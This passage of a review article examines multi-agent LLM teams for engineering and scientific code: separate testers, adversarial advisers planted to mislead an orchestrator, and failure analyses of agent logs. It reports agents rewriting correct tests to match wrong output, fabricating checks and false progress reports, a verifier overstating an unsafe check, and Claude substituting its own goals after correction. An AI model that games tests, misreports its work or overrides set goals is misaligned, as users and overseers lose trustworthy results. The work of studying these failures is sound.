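In another 30 cases (12.0%), the agent found a discrepancy and changed the test or its interpretation of the result to fit the program. For example, Kimi K3 wrote a test for a related hardening problem with the correct expected stress. When the program gave a different value, Kimi K3 treated the mismatch as an error in the test and replaced the expected stress with a calculation that reproduced the wrong output. The revised test passed, but the unchanged program failed three of five checks.

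The remaining two categories are closer to ordinary carelessness. In 11 cases (4.4%), the tests were too lenient to catch a serious error. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a tolerance larger than the displacement it was checking, so a program that returned zero would have passed. The program it submitted failed all six of the evaluator's checks. In another 15 cases (6.0%), the agent changed its program after the last test. The harness was partly responsible for these. Fourteen came from SimpleAgent, which required the latest execution to finish without an error but didn't require the agent to submit the program it had just run. In one of these runs, after the tests had passed, Luna changed how its program updated the permanent strain in a metal, and the untested version produced a negative total, which is physically impossible.

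All 249 agents had run some kind of check. The percentages describe only failed submissions, and nobody labelled the successful ones. Agents with correct programs may also have tested them only on a cube. The figures therefore show what the checks lacked when an error got through, but not how many errors a wider choice of test cases would have prevented.

### A tester that cannot read the code

These failures led Hamdi and colleagues to try a two-agent team built on SimpleAgent. The coder and tester both receive the task description but keep separate conversation histories, so the tester never sees the coder's reasoning.

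The coder writes a program, may run it up to three times, and must then pass a candidate to the tester. The tester can call a compiled version with any inputs but does not get the source code. (Compiled Python can be disassembled, so the source stays hidden only if the tester doesn't try.) The tester writes tests from the task description, runs them, and investigates anything that looks wrong. It then sends the coder the names of the failed tests and a written explanation, which can suggest causes and corrections. The coder does not receive the test files or the full output.

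The coder revises the program and passes on a new candidate. The harness reruns the earlier tests on each new version, and the tester may add, rewrite or remove tests. Only the tester can submit the program, and the harness accepts it only if there is at least one test and every test passes. The cycle can go through up to 50 candidates within the same limits of two million tokens and two hours, which the two agents share.

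An earlier paper, *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), divided the work the same way. One agent wrote code for short programming problems while another wrote tests from the requirements alone. With GPT-4, about 10% of those tests specified the wrong answer.

More recent experiments support hiding the code from the tester. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that models had written for standard programming problems, favouring faults that were hard to expose. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 318 Java methods with real bugs. When models saw the buggy version of a method, 3.84% of their tests treated the bug as correct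 behaviour and 2.98% exposed it. When they saw the repaired version, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%.

Using a stronger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from repaired code also tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code. Adding a description of the method's purpose alongside the buggy code raised the share of bug-finding tests to only 3.17%, and replacing the code with the description raised it to 4.50%. The model had to write that description from the buggy code, so some bugs carried over into it. The tester in the finite element study has an advantage because it starts from the task description itself.

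The harness reruns the tests on each new version of the program, so changes made after testing are also tested. Using a separate tester makes shared errors less likely, though the tester can still misread a parameter in the same way as the coder. The design offers less protection against tests altered to fit a wrong answer. The tester must be able to remove a mistaken test, which could otherwise block a correct program indefinitely, but this also allows it to remove a correct test.

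### What the pair achieved

With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. The 85 runs cost $65.72, or about 77 cents each. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%. All 170 runs submitted a program within the budget.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the tester. Astra wrote 70 correct programs out of 85 in single responses and 79 with Fable as tester. Fable, the best programmer in the study, wrote 74 in single responses and 75 with Astra, the best test writer, as tester. Fable's Pass³ still rose from 79.4% to 84.7%, because its failures were concentrated on fewer tasks. The pairing with the weaker test writer as tester produced more correct programs, although the gap between 79 and 75 could easily be chance.

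The coder in the team could also run its code, which a model giving a single response could not. Hamdi and colleagues didn't run Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent, so their results don't directly separate the effect of running code from the effect of having a tester. Claude Opus 5 went from 67 correct programs to 73 when it could run and revise its own work without a tester. If Astra would have gained about as much, the tester accounts for only a few of its nine extra successes.

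In one recorded run, the tester did find real errors. The task concerned a rubber-like solid under large deformation, with Fable as coder and Astra as tester. Fable's first candidate matched a known exact solution for uniform stretching to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but when Astra tried other loads and meshes, seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable used Astra's feedback to correct the tangent, the matrix that the solver uses to predict how the internal forces will change with the next small movement, and the number of failures fell to four.

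Astra then added a test in which the whole boundary slides sideways by the same amount. Nothing is stretched, so every interior point should move by that amount, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the shape functions, the formulas for how the material moves inside an element, and corrected it in the third candidate. That version passed all 27 of Astra's accumulated tests and then the independent evaluation.

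Like the uniform-shear test for the plate, the sliding test has an expected value that doesn't depend on the coder's formulas. The final program was correct and Astra had retired none of its tests, so the evaluation revealed no false alarms among them. But this is one run that Hamdi and colleagues chose as an illustration, and Fable had already solved the task in four of its five single responses.

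### Where the tester approved wrong programs

Sixteen of the 170 programs that the testers approved were wrong, six with Fable as tester and ten with Astra. Fifteen of them came from two tasks. One was to write the shape functions for the Specht triangle, an element for thin plates, and eight of its ten approved programs were wrong. The other was to solve a plate-bending problem with the same element and no helper functions, and seven of its ten were wrong. When the shape functions were supplied as a helper, both pairings solved the plate problem every time. The missed errors therefore seem to come largely from the difficulty of writing the shape functions, which models got right in only four of 75 single responses.

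On the remaining 15 tasks, the testers approved one wrong program in 150. An approval was therefore very good evidence that a program was correct on most of the tasks, but almost worthless on two. An engineer could not have told from the approval alone which kind of task it was.

The separate test-writing scores did not predict this. Fable and Astra both scored 100% on tests for the Specht shape functions, meaning that every test accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones assigned to it. But as testers in a team, they approved wrong versions of the same functions in eight of ten runs. The most likely explanation is that the faulty programs written for the benchmark are easier to catch than the mistakes a strong coder makes. Hamdi and colleagues note that the test-writing scores don't directly measure whether agents can detect errors in their own code.

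### The false alarms that nobody counted

The study reports no false-alarm rate for its testers. The final scores reflect cases where a false alarm led the coder to break a correct candidate program permanently, but not cases where the coder later restored it, or the time spent on complaints about correct work. Running every test the testers wrote, including those they later removed, against the reference programs would supply much of the missing data.

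*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured false alarms, where a tester rejects correct code, on small Python functions. One tester got a list of rules that the function had to follow. The other got only a short request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. On three tasks with tricky behaviour, the tester with the rules raised no false alarms, while the tester without them rejected correct code in 33% of its checks. When functions from Python's standard library defined the right answers, the rates were zero with the rules and 68% without them.

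The tester without the rules also caused mistaken corrections. One function had to format a length of time and leave out any unit equal to zero. The tester lacked this rule, and its tests required "1h 0m 0s" where the right answer was "1h", so the repairs were directed at the wrong output and none of the programs ended up correct. However, a specification helps catch only the errors its rules cover. After Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the number of faulty programs the tester caught fell from 30 out of 30 to 6.

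The finite element tester had a detailed specification, which should have limited its false alarms. But even with a complete description of a plate, a tester still has to calculate how far it bends and can get that wrong, whereas the rules for formatting a time nearly give the answer. Fable scored zero on tests for the plate-bending tasks, possibly because it often made such errors.

The cost of the second agent is also hard to judge. Claude Opus 5 alone in SimpleAgent cost $38.54 for its 85 runs, a little over half as much as the better pair. A single agent had the same limits on total tokens and time as a pair. But there are no runs of Astra alone in SimpleAgent, so it is unknown whether Astra would have done as well by using the tester's share of the tokens and time to run more tests of its own.

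## Engineering calculations in which one adviser misleads the leader

In the one-round model, the orchestrator acts on every alarm. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) measured how often an orchestrator, which they call the leader, follows bad advice. They instructed one adviser to argue for a wrong answer, which they had usually chosen in advance so they could tell from the leader's final answer whether the advice had worked.

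### How the leader decides

The leader explains the problem to its advisers, who reply in a fixed order. When the leader states a preliminary decision, the harness instructs it to reconsider the whole conversation and either confirm the decision or list its remaining doubts. The discussion lasts up to five rounds. In most experiments, all the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

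A run counts as misled if the leader's final answer matches the wrong suggestion, as rejected if the leader gives any other answer, and as undecided if the leader never settles on an answer. In the baseline, one adviser gives misleading advice on a problem about water in a pipe, and the leader's instructions warn it about misleading advice. In 30 runs, the leader was misled 13 times, rejected the advice 14 times and reached no decision three times.

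Wiesmeier and colleagues then changed one or two things at a time and ran nearly every variation 30 times. They used Fisher's exact test to compare the shares of outcomes. This test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of values in two groups, for the number of rounds.

The researchers chose 30 runs after running the baseline 100 times. According to Wiesmeier's supplement, *Adversarial robustness of multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, the distribution of outcomes stayed close to its final value from the 26th run onward. This shows only that one series settled down, and another series of 30 could still give a rather different result. For 13 misled runs in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the misled rate is about 25% to 63%. The study also compares 80 variations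 with the same baseline, so about four could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none had any effect. The large differences are therefore much more trustworthy than the small ones.

### The pressure loss in a pipe

Friction makes water lose pressure as it flows through a pipe, and engineers need to know the loss to choose a pump. The Darcy–Weisbach formula gives it as

Δp = f × (L/D) × (ρv²/2)

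where L is the pipe's length, D is its diameter, ρ is the density of the water, v is its speed, and f is the friction factor, a pure number that depends on the flow and the roughness of the wall. The other quantities are easy to measure or look up, so f is the natural place for a mistake to hide.

In one example, water flows at 2 metres per second through a pipe 100 metres long and 0.1 metres in diameter, and the Darcy friction factor, f, is 0.02. L/D is 1,000 and ρv²/2 is 2,000 pascals, so the pressure loss is 0.02 × 1,000 × 2,000 = 40,000 pascals, or 40 kPa. An adviser could plausibly make the mistake of saying that f should be 0.005, because some engineers use the Fanning friction factor, which is a quarter of the Darcy one. The calculated loss would then fall to 10 kPa, and a pump chosen to match it would be too weak.

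The leader can test the suggestion by working out f for itself. It first needs the Reynolds number, Re = vD/ν, where ν is the water's kinematic viscosity, about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. Here Re is 200,000, which means that the flow is turbulent. Santa Clara University's *Water flowing in pipes*, a textbook chapter, gives an approximation for this case:

1/√f = −2 log₁₀(k/(3.7D) + 5.74/Re^0.9)

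where k is the height of the roughness on the pipe wall. EPANET's *The Network Model*, from the manual of a program that simulates water networks, lists a roughness for new steel pipe equivalent to 0.046 millimetres. This gives f = 0.0187 and a loss of about 37 kPa. For galvanized iron, f is 0.023 and the loss is 46 kPa. Even a perfectly smooth pipe would have a friction factor of about 0.0155, so the leader can reject 0.005 without knowing what the pipe is made of.

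The pipe in the study has the same diameter but is only 10 metres long, and the water moves at 1 centimetre per second. Re is 1,000, so the flow is smooth, or laminar. The correct friction factor f is therefore 64/Re = 0.064, and the pressure loss is 0.32 pascals. The misleading adviser maintained that f is always 25/Re, which gives a loss of 0.125 pascals. A leader could check this with the Hagen–Poiseuille law, which follows from the balance of forces in the water and doesn't use a friction factor. With a dynamic viscosity μ of 0.001 pascal-seconds, the loss is 32μLv/D² = 0.32 pascals.

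In one of the published conversations, the leader objected that 25/Re was valid only for laminar flow, calculated that the flow was laminar, and accepted the formula. It never checked the coefficient 25, and when the harness prompted it to reconsider, it found everything consistent. In another conversation, the leader had already calculated 0.32 pascals before the adviser responded. It compared the two results and kept its own formula.

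The misled rate counts both leaders that abandon a right answer and leaders that never had an answer as failures. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) separates these cases by counting how often agents change their answers on questions that all the honest agents had right at the start.

### What raised and lowered the misled rate

Without the warning, the leader was misled in all 30 runs. Telling it instead that the future of mankind depended on a correct solution reduced this only to 26. With the warning, the leader was misled in 13 runs, and removing the instruction to be concise reduced this to 4. Wiesmeier and colleagues suspect that a leader that can write more is more likely to solve the problem before it receives the advice, as in the second conversation.

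Of 18 changes to the adviser's tone, arguments or instructions, only one raised the rate at which the leader was misled, and that rise could easily be chance. The original instructions may already have been about as effective as any, or the baseline's 13 may have been high by chance.

The other tasks were the bending of a beam, four short mathematics exercises, and two puzzles about crossing every bridge in a town exactly once. The beam calculation depends on the second moment of area, which measures how strongly a cross-section resists bending. For a rectangular beam of width b and height h under a vertical load, it is bh³/12. The table shows how each wrong suggestion changes the answer and in how many runs the leader was misled.

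| Wrong suggestion | Effect on the answer | Misled runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam: formula for a square section | Deflection halved | 1 |
| Beam: formula for a triangular section | Deflection tripled | 2 |
| Beam: width and height swapped | Deflection quadrupled | 16 |
| 8 + 13 = 20 | 5% too low | 2 |
| 8/13 = 0.614 | 0.2% too low | 15 |

Larger errors were not always easier for the leader to catch. The swapped formula has the largest effect on the deflection, yet it misled the leader most often, probably because hb³/12 looks almost the same as bh³/12. To reject it, the leader has to work out which side of the beam the load bends. The leader accepted the division error because it took 0.614 for a rounded value. Both cases count equally as misled, although the division error would rarely matter and the swapped formula could ruin a design.

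The bridge puzzles fit this pattern. A wrong starting point misled the leader in 2 runs, and a wrong opening sequence did so in 12. The wrong sequence crosses every bridge between two islands while other bridges behind it are still uncrossed. The leader can notice the error only by following the route further.

Adding honest advisers helped, but the result depended on who spoke first.

| Advisers in speaking order | Misled | Rejected |
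|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 13 | 14 |
| Honest, misleading | 0 | 30 |
| Misleading, honest | 9 | 19 |
| Honest, misleading, misleading | 0 | 30 |
| Misleading, honest, misleading | 8 | 20 |
| Honest, misleading, honest | 3 | 24 |
| Misleading, honest, honest | 14 | 12 |

Reordering the same advisers raised the number of runs in which the leader was misled from 0 to 9, from 0 to 8 and from 3 to 14, all larger differences than chance would readily explain. Wiesmeier and colleagues call this a first-mover effect and compare it to anchoring, the human tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. That can't be the whole explanation, because two misleading advisers with no honest one misled the leader in only 3 runs. The group tentatively suggests that the two supported each other too obviously.

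The advisers' labels also affected how often the leader was misled. When a misleading adviser spoke first in the misleading–honest–misleading team, giving the advisers names raised the misled count from 8 to 21, and calling them experts raised it to 18. In a different setting, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) found that changing only which model was displayed as running a risky subagent could raise the rate at which an orchestrator adopted the subagent's claims from 56% to 71%.

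### Stronger leaders

With GPT-4o or o3-mini (a small OpenAI reasoning model) as leader, the number of misled runs fell to zero. Wiesmeier and colleagues say this held across all tested conditions, but they tried these leaders only on the pipe problem with one adviser. Zero in 30 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

Rejecting bad advice doesn't guarantee a right answer. GPT-4o rejected the adviser's formula in 29 runs but got the pressure loss right in only 18. In the beam calculation with the triangular formula, GPT-4o mini rejected the advice in 27 runs and was right in 8. A team that tracked only whether its leader rejected bad advice would count that beam calculation as a success.

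More recent evidence suggests that wrong advice still misleads stronger models. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from six existing tests. GPT 5.5 scored 16% to 24% lower than it did without the suggestions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6% to 16% lower. The largest drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks. These suggestions came from a user, whom a model has more reason to obey than a fellow agent, so the results may not apply to teams.

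A general warning helped only partly, and on a set of software repairs it made almost no difference to two of the three models tested with it. Running tests was more useful. Even agents that Wu and colleagues instructed always to follow the wrong suggestion solved 50% to 61% of those repairs, because test results let them correct themselves.

### Whether wrong advice lengthens the discussion

The baseline discussions averaged 2.8 rounds. They averaged 2.1 without the warning, when the leader was always misled, and 2.0 with GPT-4o as leader, which was never misled. The length of a discussion therefore does little to distinguish quick acceptance of misleading advice from quick rejection. Wu and colleagues also found that misleading suggestions hardly changed the average number of turns.

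Discussions were longest when the leader could neither accept the advice nor reach a decision. When the adviser was free to choose its own error, the average rose to 4.2 rounds, and the leader was misled in only 4 runs but reached no decision in 20. Adding honest advisers could also leave the leader undecided, as happened in 17 of 30 runs with one misleading adviser followed by four honest ones.

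Wiesmeier and colleagues report that teams with only honest advisers also had long discussions and often failed to decide, apparently because the warned leader kept looking for a misleading adviser that didn't exist. This suggests that a warning can hinder a team when the advice is sound. The paper's result tables omit these teams, so readers can't tell how many rounds the wrong advice itself added.

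### How far this applies to honest errors

A leader that reads "use 0.005" has the same problem whether the adviser is lying or has confused two conventions. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) defines faulty and adversarial agents as indistinguishable to the other agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that orchestrators also leave contrary evidence unused in ordinary runs. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a leader can accept a confident wrong claim even when a short calculation would refute it.

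The study's rates are harder to apply to honest mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes errors that arise at random from those whose content and position an adversary selects. An honest adviser may also withdraw its claim when the leader shows it a calculation, while the misleading one has instructions to persist. Persistence matters because a single stubborn and persuasive agent can take over a group's opinion, as *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) found. The study may therefore overstate the harm from honest mistakes. On the other hand, its baseline leader had a warning that an ordinary orchestrator might not have.

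The misled rate also carries no penalty for ignoring every adviser, although real checkers are often right.

The most important difference is probably that honest errors are often shared. In the study, the honest advisers didn't share the misleading adviser's belief, so they could contradict it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the overlap varies a lot between pairs. In four examples from a test of difficult science questions in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), both models gave the same wrong answer in 2% to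 47% of the cases where at least one was wrong.

Agents can also share an error because they consult the same source. EPANET's *Analysis Algorithms*, another chapter of the manual, prints the formula for turbulent friction with a natural logarithm where the textbook has a base-10 one. This makes f about 5.3 times too small. For the steel pipe, it gives 0.0035 and a loss of 7 kPa. If every agent used that page, an honest adviser speaking first would make the leader more confident in the wrong answer. The smooth-pipe test would not detect the error either if the leader calculated the limit with the same misprinted formula. The Haaland equation, a separate approximation in Santa Clara University's chapter, gives 0.0184 for the same pipe and would reveal the error.

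## Failed runs traced from the first error to the orchestrator's answer

Wiesmeier and colleagues planted the wrong advice, so they knew where each failure began. When an ordinary run fails, someone has to find that point in a log that may hold hundreds of messages. Early studies sorted failures by type or named the agent to blame. A study from November 2026 follows each error from the step where it entered to the final answer. Tracing the error this way also shows what the agents could have noticed before the run ended. Most of the runs in this research involve web searches and question answering, but a few development accounts describe similar failures in scientific computing.

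### Sorting failures by type

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes that several later studies have used. Six experts read the records of seven agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Starting without a list, they described the failures they saw and grouped similar ones into modes. They then labelled the same records separately to test whether the definitions were clear. Where they disagreed, they revised the definitions and tried again.

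The human annotators' final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It fell to 0.79 on systems they had not used to develop the list. A language model applying the definitions reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

Five of MAST's failure modes concern the design of the system and its instructions, such as ignoring part of the task. Six concern coordination, such as ignoring another agent's input. The last three concern verification: the team stops too early, checks the work incompletely or not at all, or checks it and approves a faulty result. MAST calls this last mode, which is a missed error, "incorrect verification".

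None of the 14 failure modes in MAST covers false alarms, in which a checker rejects correct work. If the coder then broke that work, an annotator would have to label the run with another mode, such as derailment or repeated steps. Counts based on MAST therefore can't show how often false alarms cause failures.

The systems that Cemri and colleagues measured failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but they ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so these rates are out of date. The failure modes still apply to newer models. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification separated failed from successful runs better than any other mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones, so it is a poor explanation of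 that model's failures.

### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. For each failure, three experts identified the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. An error was decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several such errors, the earliest one counted.

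The experts judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning the teams. This took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Language models did much worse at the time, with the best automatic method identifying the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Suppose an agent invents a value for the rod's diffusivity, the orchestrator copies it into the plan, and the coder uses it. Who&When would record one agent and one step. That record helps in deciding which agent to improve, but it doesn't show whether the log contained evidence against the number or whether the orchestrator could have noticed.

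### A record of 95 failures

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers these missing parts. Its record for each run has 38 fields, which describe where the first error entered, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it, who noticed, and how the team responded.

The researchers illustrate the record with a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. The error began when, instead of searching for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. The false belief that Alex had received the question then spread through the rest of the run. Two screens showed evidence against this belief, but the agent did not notice or correct the mistake. It reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

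The sample contains 95 runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the records that Cemri and colleagues published. Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated them, with a separate instance reading each run in full. No humans labelled the same runs with this protocol, so we don't know how well they would agree with Claude. The Who&When labels provide a partial check. In 52 of the 88 runs, the step Claude marked as the origin of the failure was within one step of the decisive step that human experts had named.

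In the Who&When runs, the error first appeared a median of 18% of the way through. In 37 of them, it appeared before the decisive step, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. Across all 95 runs, 40 errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 25 were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact or reported a check without any basis.

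### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the final answer. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These 60 runs make up 88% of the 68, and agents acted on the evidence in only seven.

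The 88%, like Tian and Zhang's count of wrong diagnoses, covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. A reader who knows the run failed will also spot contradictions more easily than an agent in the middle of the task.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. Teams responded in 34, usually by replanning or retrying. No response completely removed the false belief or bad plan the team was working from, and only four removed part of it.

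This zero is weaker evidence against the teams than it looks, because the researchers traced the earliest error whose effects reached the failure, a definition that excludes any error the team had fully corrected. The teams did correct other mistakes. In 11 runs, the human experts named an earlier step than Claude did, and in most of these the agents had repaired the mistake at the earlier step and failed because of a different one.

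### Why "incorrect verification" explains so little

Claude also assigned MAST modes to the 95 runs and labeled 44 of them "incorrect verification". The errors that the checkers approved began in five ways. The table gives an invented example of each for the heated rod.

| How the error began | Runs | Similar error in the rod problem | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The planner solves for the settled state instead of ten minutes | The method with the request |
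| Fabrication | 16 | An agent cites a diffusivity from a handbook it never opened | The number with the handbook |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | The orchestrator tells the coder that the rod is copper | The assigned task with the request |
| Misread observation | 4 | An agent reads the temperature at the wrong point | The reported number with the program's output |
| Defective brief | 2 | The engineer gives the length in the wrong unit | The request with the real rod |

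A checker that only confirmed that the code did what the coder intended would approve the work in all five cases. Telling it to check more carefully would not help much, because the evidence it needs in each case is outside the material it checks. To detect a corrupted handoff, for example, it needs the user's original words, which a specialist often doesn't receive.

The researchers judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 70 of the 95 runs, compared with 20 for ordinary tests. They estimated this from the logs, and nobody reran the teams with such a checker. A sample of failures also can't show how many false alarms the checker would have raised in runs that were going well.

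### Replanning without giving up the wrong belief

Twenty-nine of the 95 runs came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team from Microsoft. Its orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. It also keeps a progress ledger, where it can note that the team is repeating the same steps. Partly because of this ledger, a problem was flagged in 41% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 25% of runs by the other large group of teams.

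The orchestrator often noticed a loop and made a new plan. The plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. The failed repair in the rod example follows the same pattern, because the Coder refines the grid but leaves the wrong diffusivity in place.

The researchers judged that restoring the agent's own saved state from just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the team would have repeated the error.

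In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The experts had blamed the orchestrator in four of the 25 and another agent, usually the web browser, in the other 21. A text search of the raw logs identified the crashes and the harness's answers, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's reading.

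A scientific project shows the same persistence over a much longer period, though with a single supervised agent. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the spacing of galaxies, and large-scale motions blur it. The amount of blurring in the observations depends on the angle to our line of sight, but the agent had chosen a design that assumed it was the same in every direction.

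The tests correctly reported errors of 8% to 86%. For 33 of the project's 57 sessions, the agent responded by adjusting coefficients, and each change improved one prediction while worsening another. Nguyen then told the agent that the design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, but it reaffirmed the design. It adopted a new design only when Nguyen named the missing physics. It implemented that design in a single session, and the errors fell to between 1% and 2%.

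Naming the missing effect gave the agent new information about galaxies, which a general request to reconsider did not. This is one project, and Nguyen did not test whether pointing the agent to the right part of the reference code would have worked as well. Still, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found something similar in ordinary coding, where telling an agent once which tests had failed achieved as much as about three rounds of insisting that something was wrong.

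### When debating agents agree too early

The 95-run study contains no successful runs, so it can't show which errors occur only in failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares failed debates with successful ones. In these debates, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The paper presents a taxonomy built from 3,211 failed debates, most of them about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The taxonomy has six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence.

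Language models did most of the sorting, but in this study humans checked the result. Three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described the errors before they saw the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels. The researchers then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. The table gives the share of debates with each kind of error.

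| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Some of the gap in recovery is inevitable, since a debate that recovers from its errors usually succeeds. More surprisingly, the first two rows show that successful groups made about as many reasoning and evidence errors as failed ones, so the difference lay in what happened after those errors. Early agreement seems to make correction harder. After a premature consensus, agents were 1.6 times as likely as usual to ignore a later correction and 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result.

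Pitre and colleagues also compared teams on the same questions. When agents could retrieve documents, their failure rate on two sets of questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held. Groups with a hierarchy wavered less but did not fail less often. These agents ran on open-weight models, some very small, so the rates may not apply to current scientific teams.

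### Errors that begin with the orchestrator

An orchestrator can also introduce the first error. In ten of the 95 failures, the orchestrator gave its specialists a garbled version of the task or a different one, so they never received the real question.

A similar problem occurred in quantumbench, a small scientific project in which Bass had Claude design the work and write instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex implemented exact solutions to five problems in quantum mechanics. Claude repeatedly invented goals that Bass had not set, and kept to its own interpretation after explicit correction. Bass sorted Claude's errors into five groups. The most serious was substituting goals, followed by leaving code restructuring unfinished and losing context. The log contains one clear error by Codex and another that both agents may have caused. All five programs eventually matched the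 values in a standard textbook.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the architect, because Bass counted Codex as correct when it followed the instructions. A coder that noticed a wrong goal and objected would have been more useful but would have earned no extra credit. Quantumbench had only one pair of agents and one person keeping the log, so it is an example of how instructions can spread an error, not evidence that Claude is a worse architect than Codex would be.

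False claims can also pass from a checker to the orchestrator. In one run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, an agent annotated an old program and checked its syntax without executing it, which was the safe way to handle untrusted code. A second agent, assigned to verify this work, ran the program and presented that as a stronger check. The orchestrator preferred the second reply and repeated its claim as positive evidence, although the log showed that the check was not safe. The program turned out to be harmless.

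If the orchestrator can distort both the task and the findings, it may be better to send the checker's report directly to a specialist. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* recommends this, partly because models that reviewed finished code did barely better than chance in its experiments.

### A fault that did not exist

The clearest scientific example of a false alarm that determined what the agents did next comes from HelixForge, one of eight projects described in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues. HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA data so that researchers can test programs that search for mutations. The data consist of short sequences, called reads, from both strands of the DNA. An inserted mutation should normally appear about equally often on both strands, and an audit program checked for this.

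An early version of the audit wrongly reported an imbalance because it downsampled the data, using only some of the reads. With so few reads, chance alone can produce an uneven split. If a mutation appears in eight reads, a split of six to two or more uneven occurs 29% of the time with no real imbalance, whereas a split of 60 to 20 among 80 reads almost never does. The agents believed the report and modified the GPU code that inserts the mutations, although that code was not at fault.

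The checker here was an ordinary program, so false alarms are not limited to language models. The HelixForge developers concluded that when a test fails, someone must first establish whether the program is wrong or the test rests on a wrong assumption. People can also mistake a checker's error for an error in the work being checked. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), researchers who built a set of software tasks found 28 defects in their verifier, and they had first blamed the model being checked for all but one.

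More often, the published accounts describe a checker that found a real fault and handled it badly. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) presents a team that decides where to put material in a part to maximize its stiffness or minimize its stress. In one run, the program crashed and the Reviewer suggested a correction that introduced a new error. The team eventually fixed the new error, but the recovery depended on that error crashing the next execution, which exposed it.

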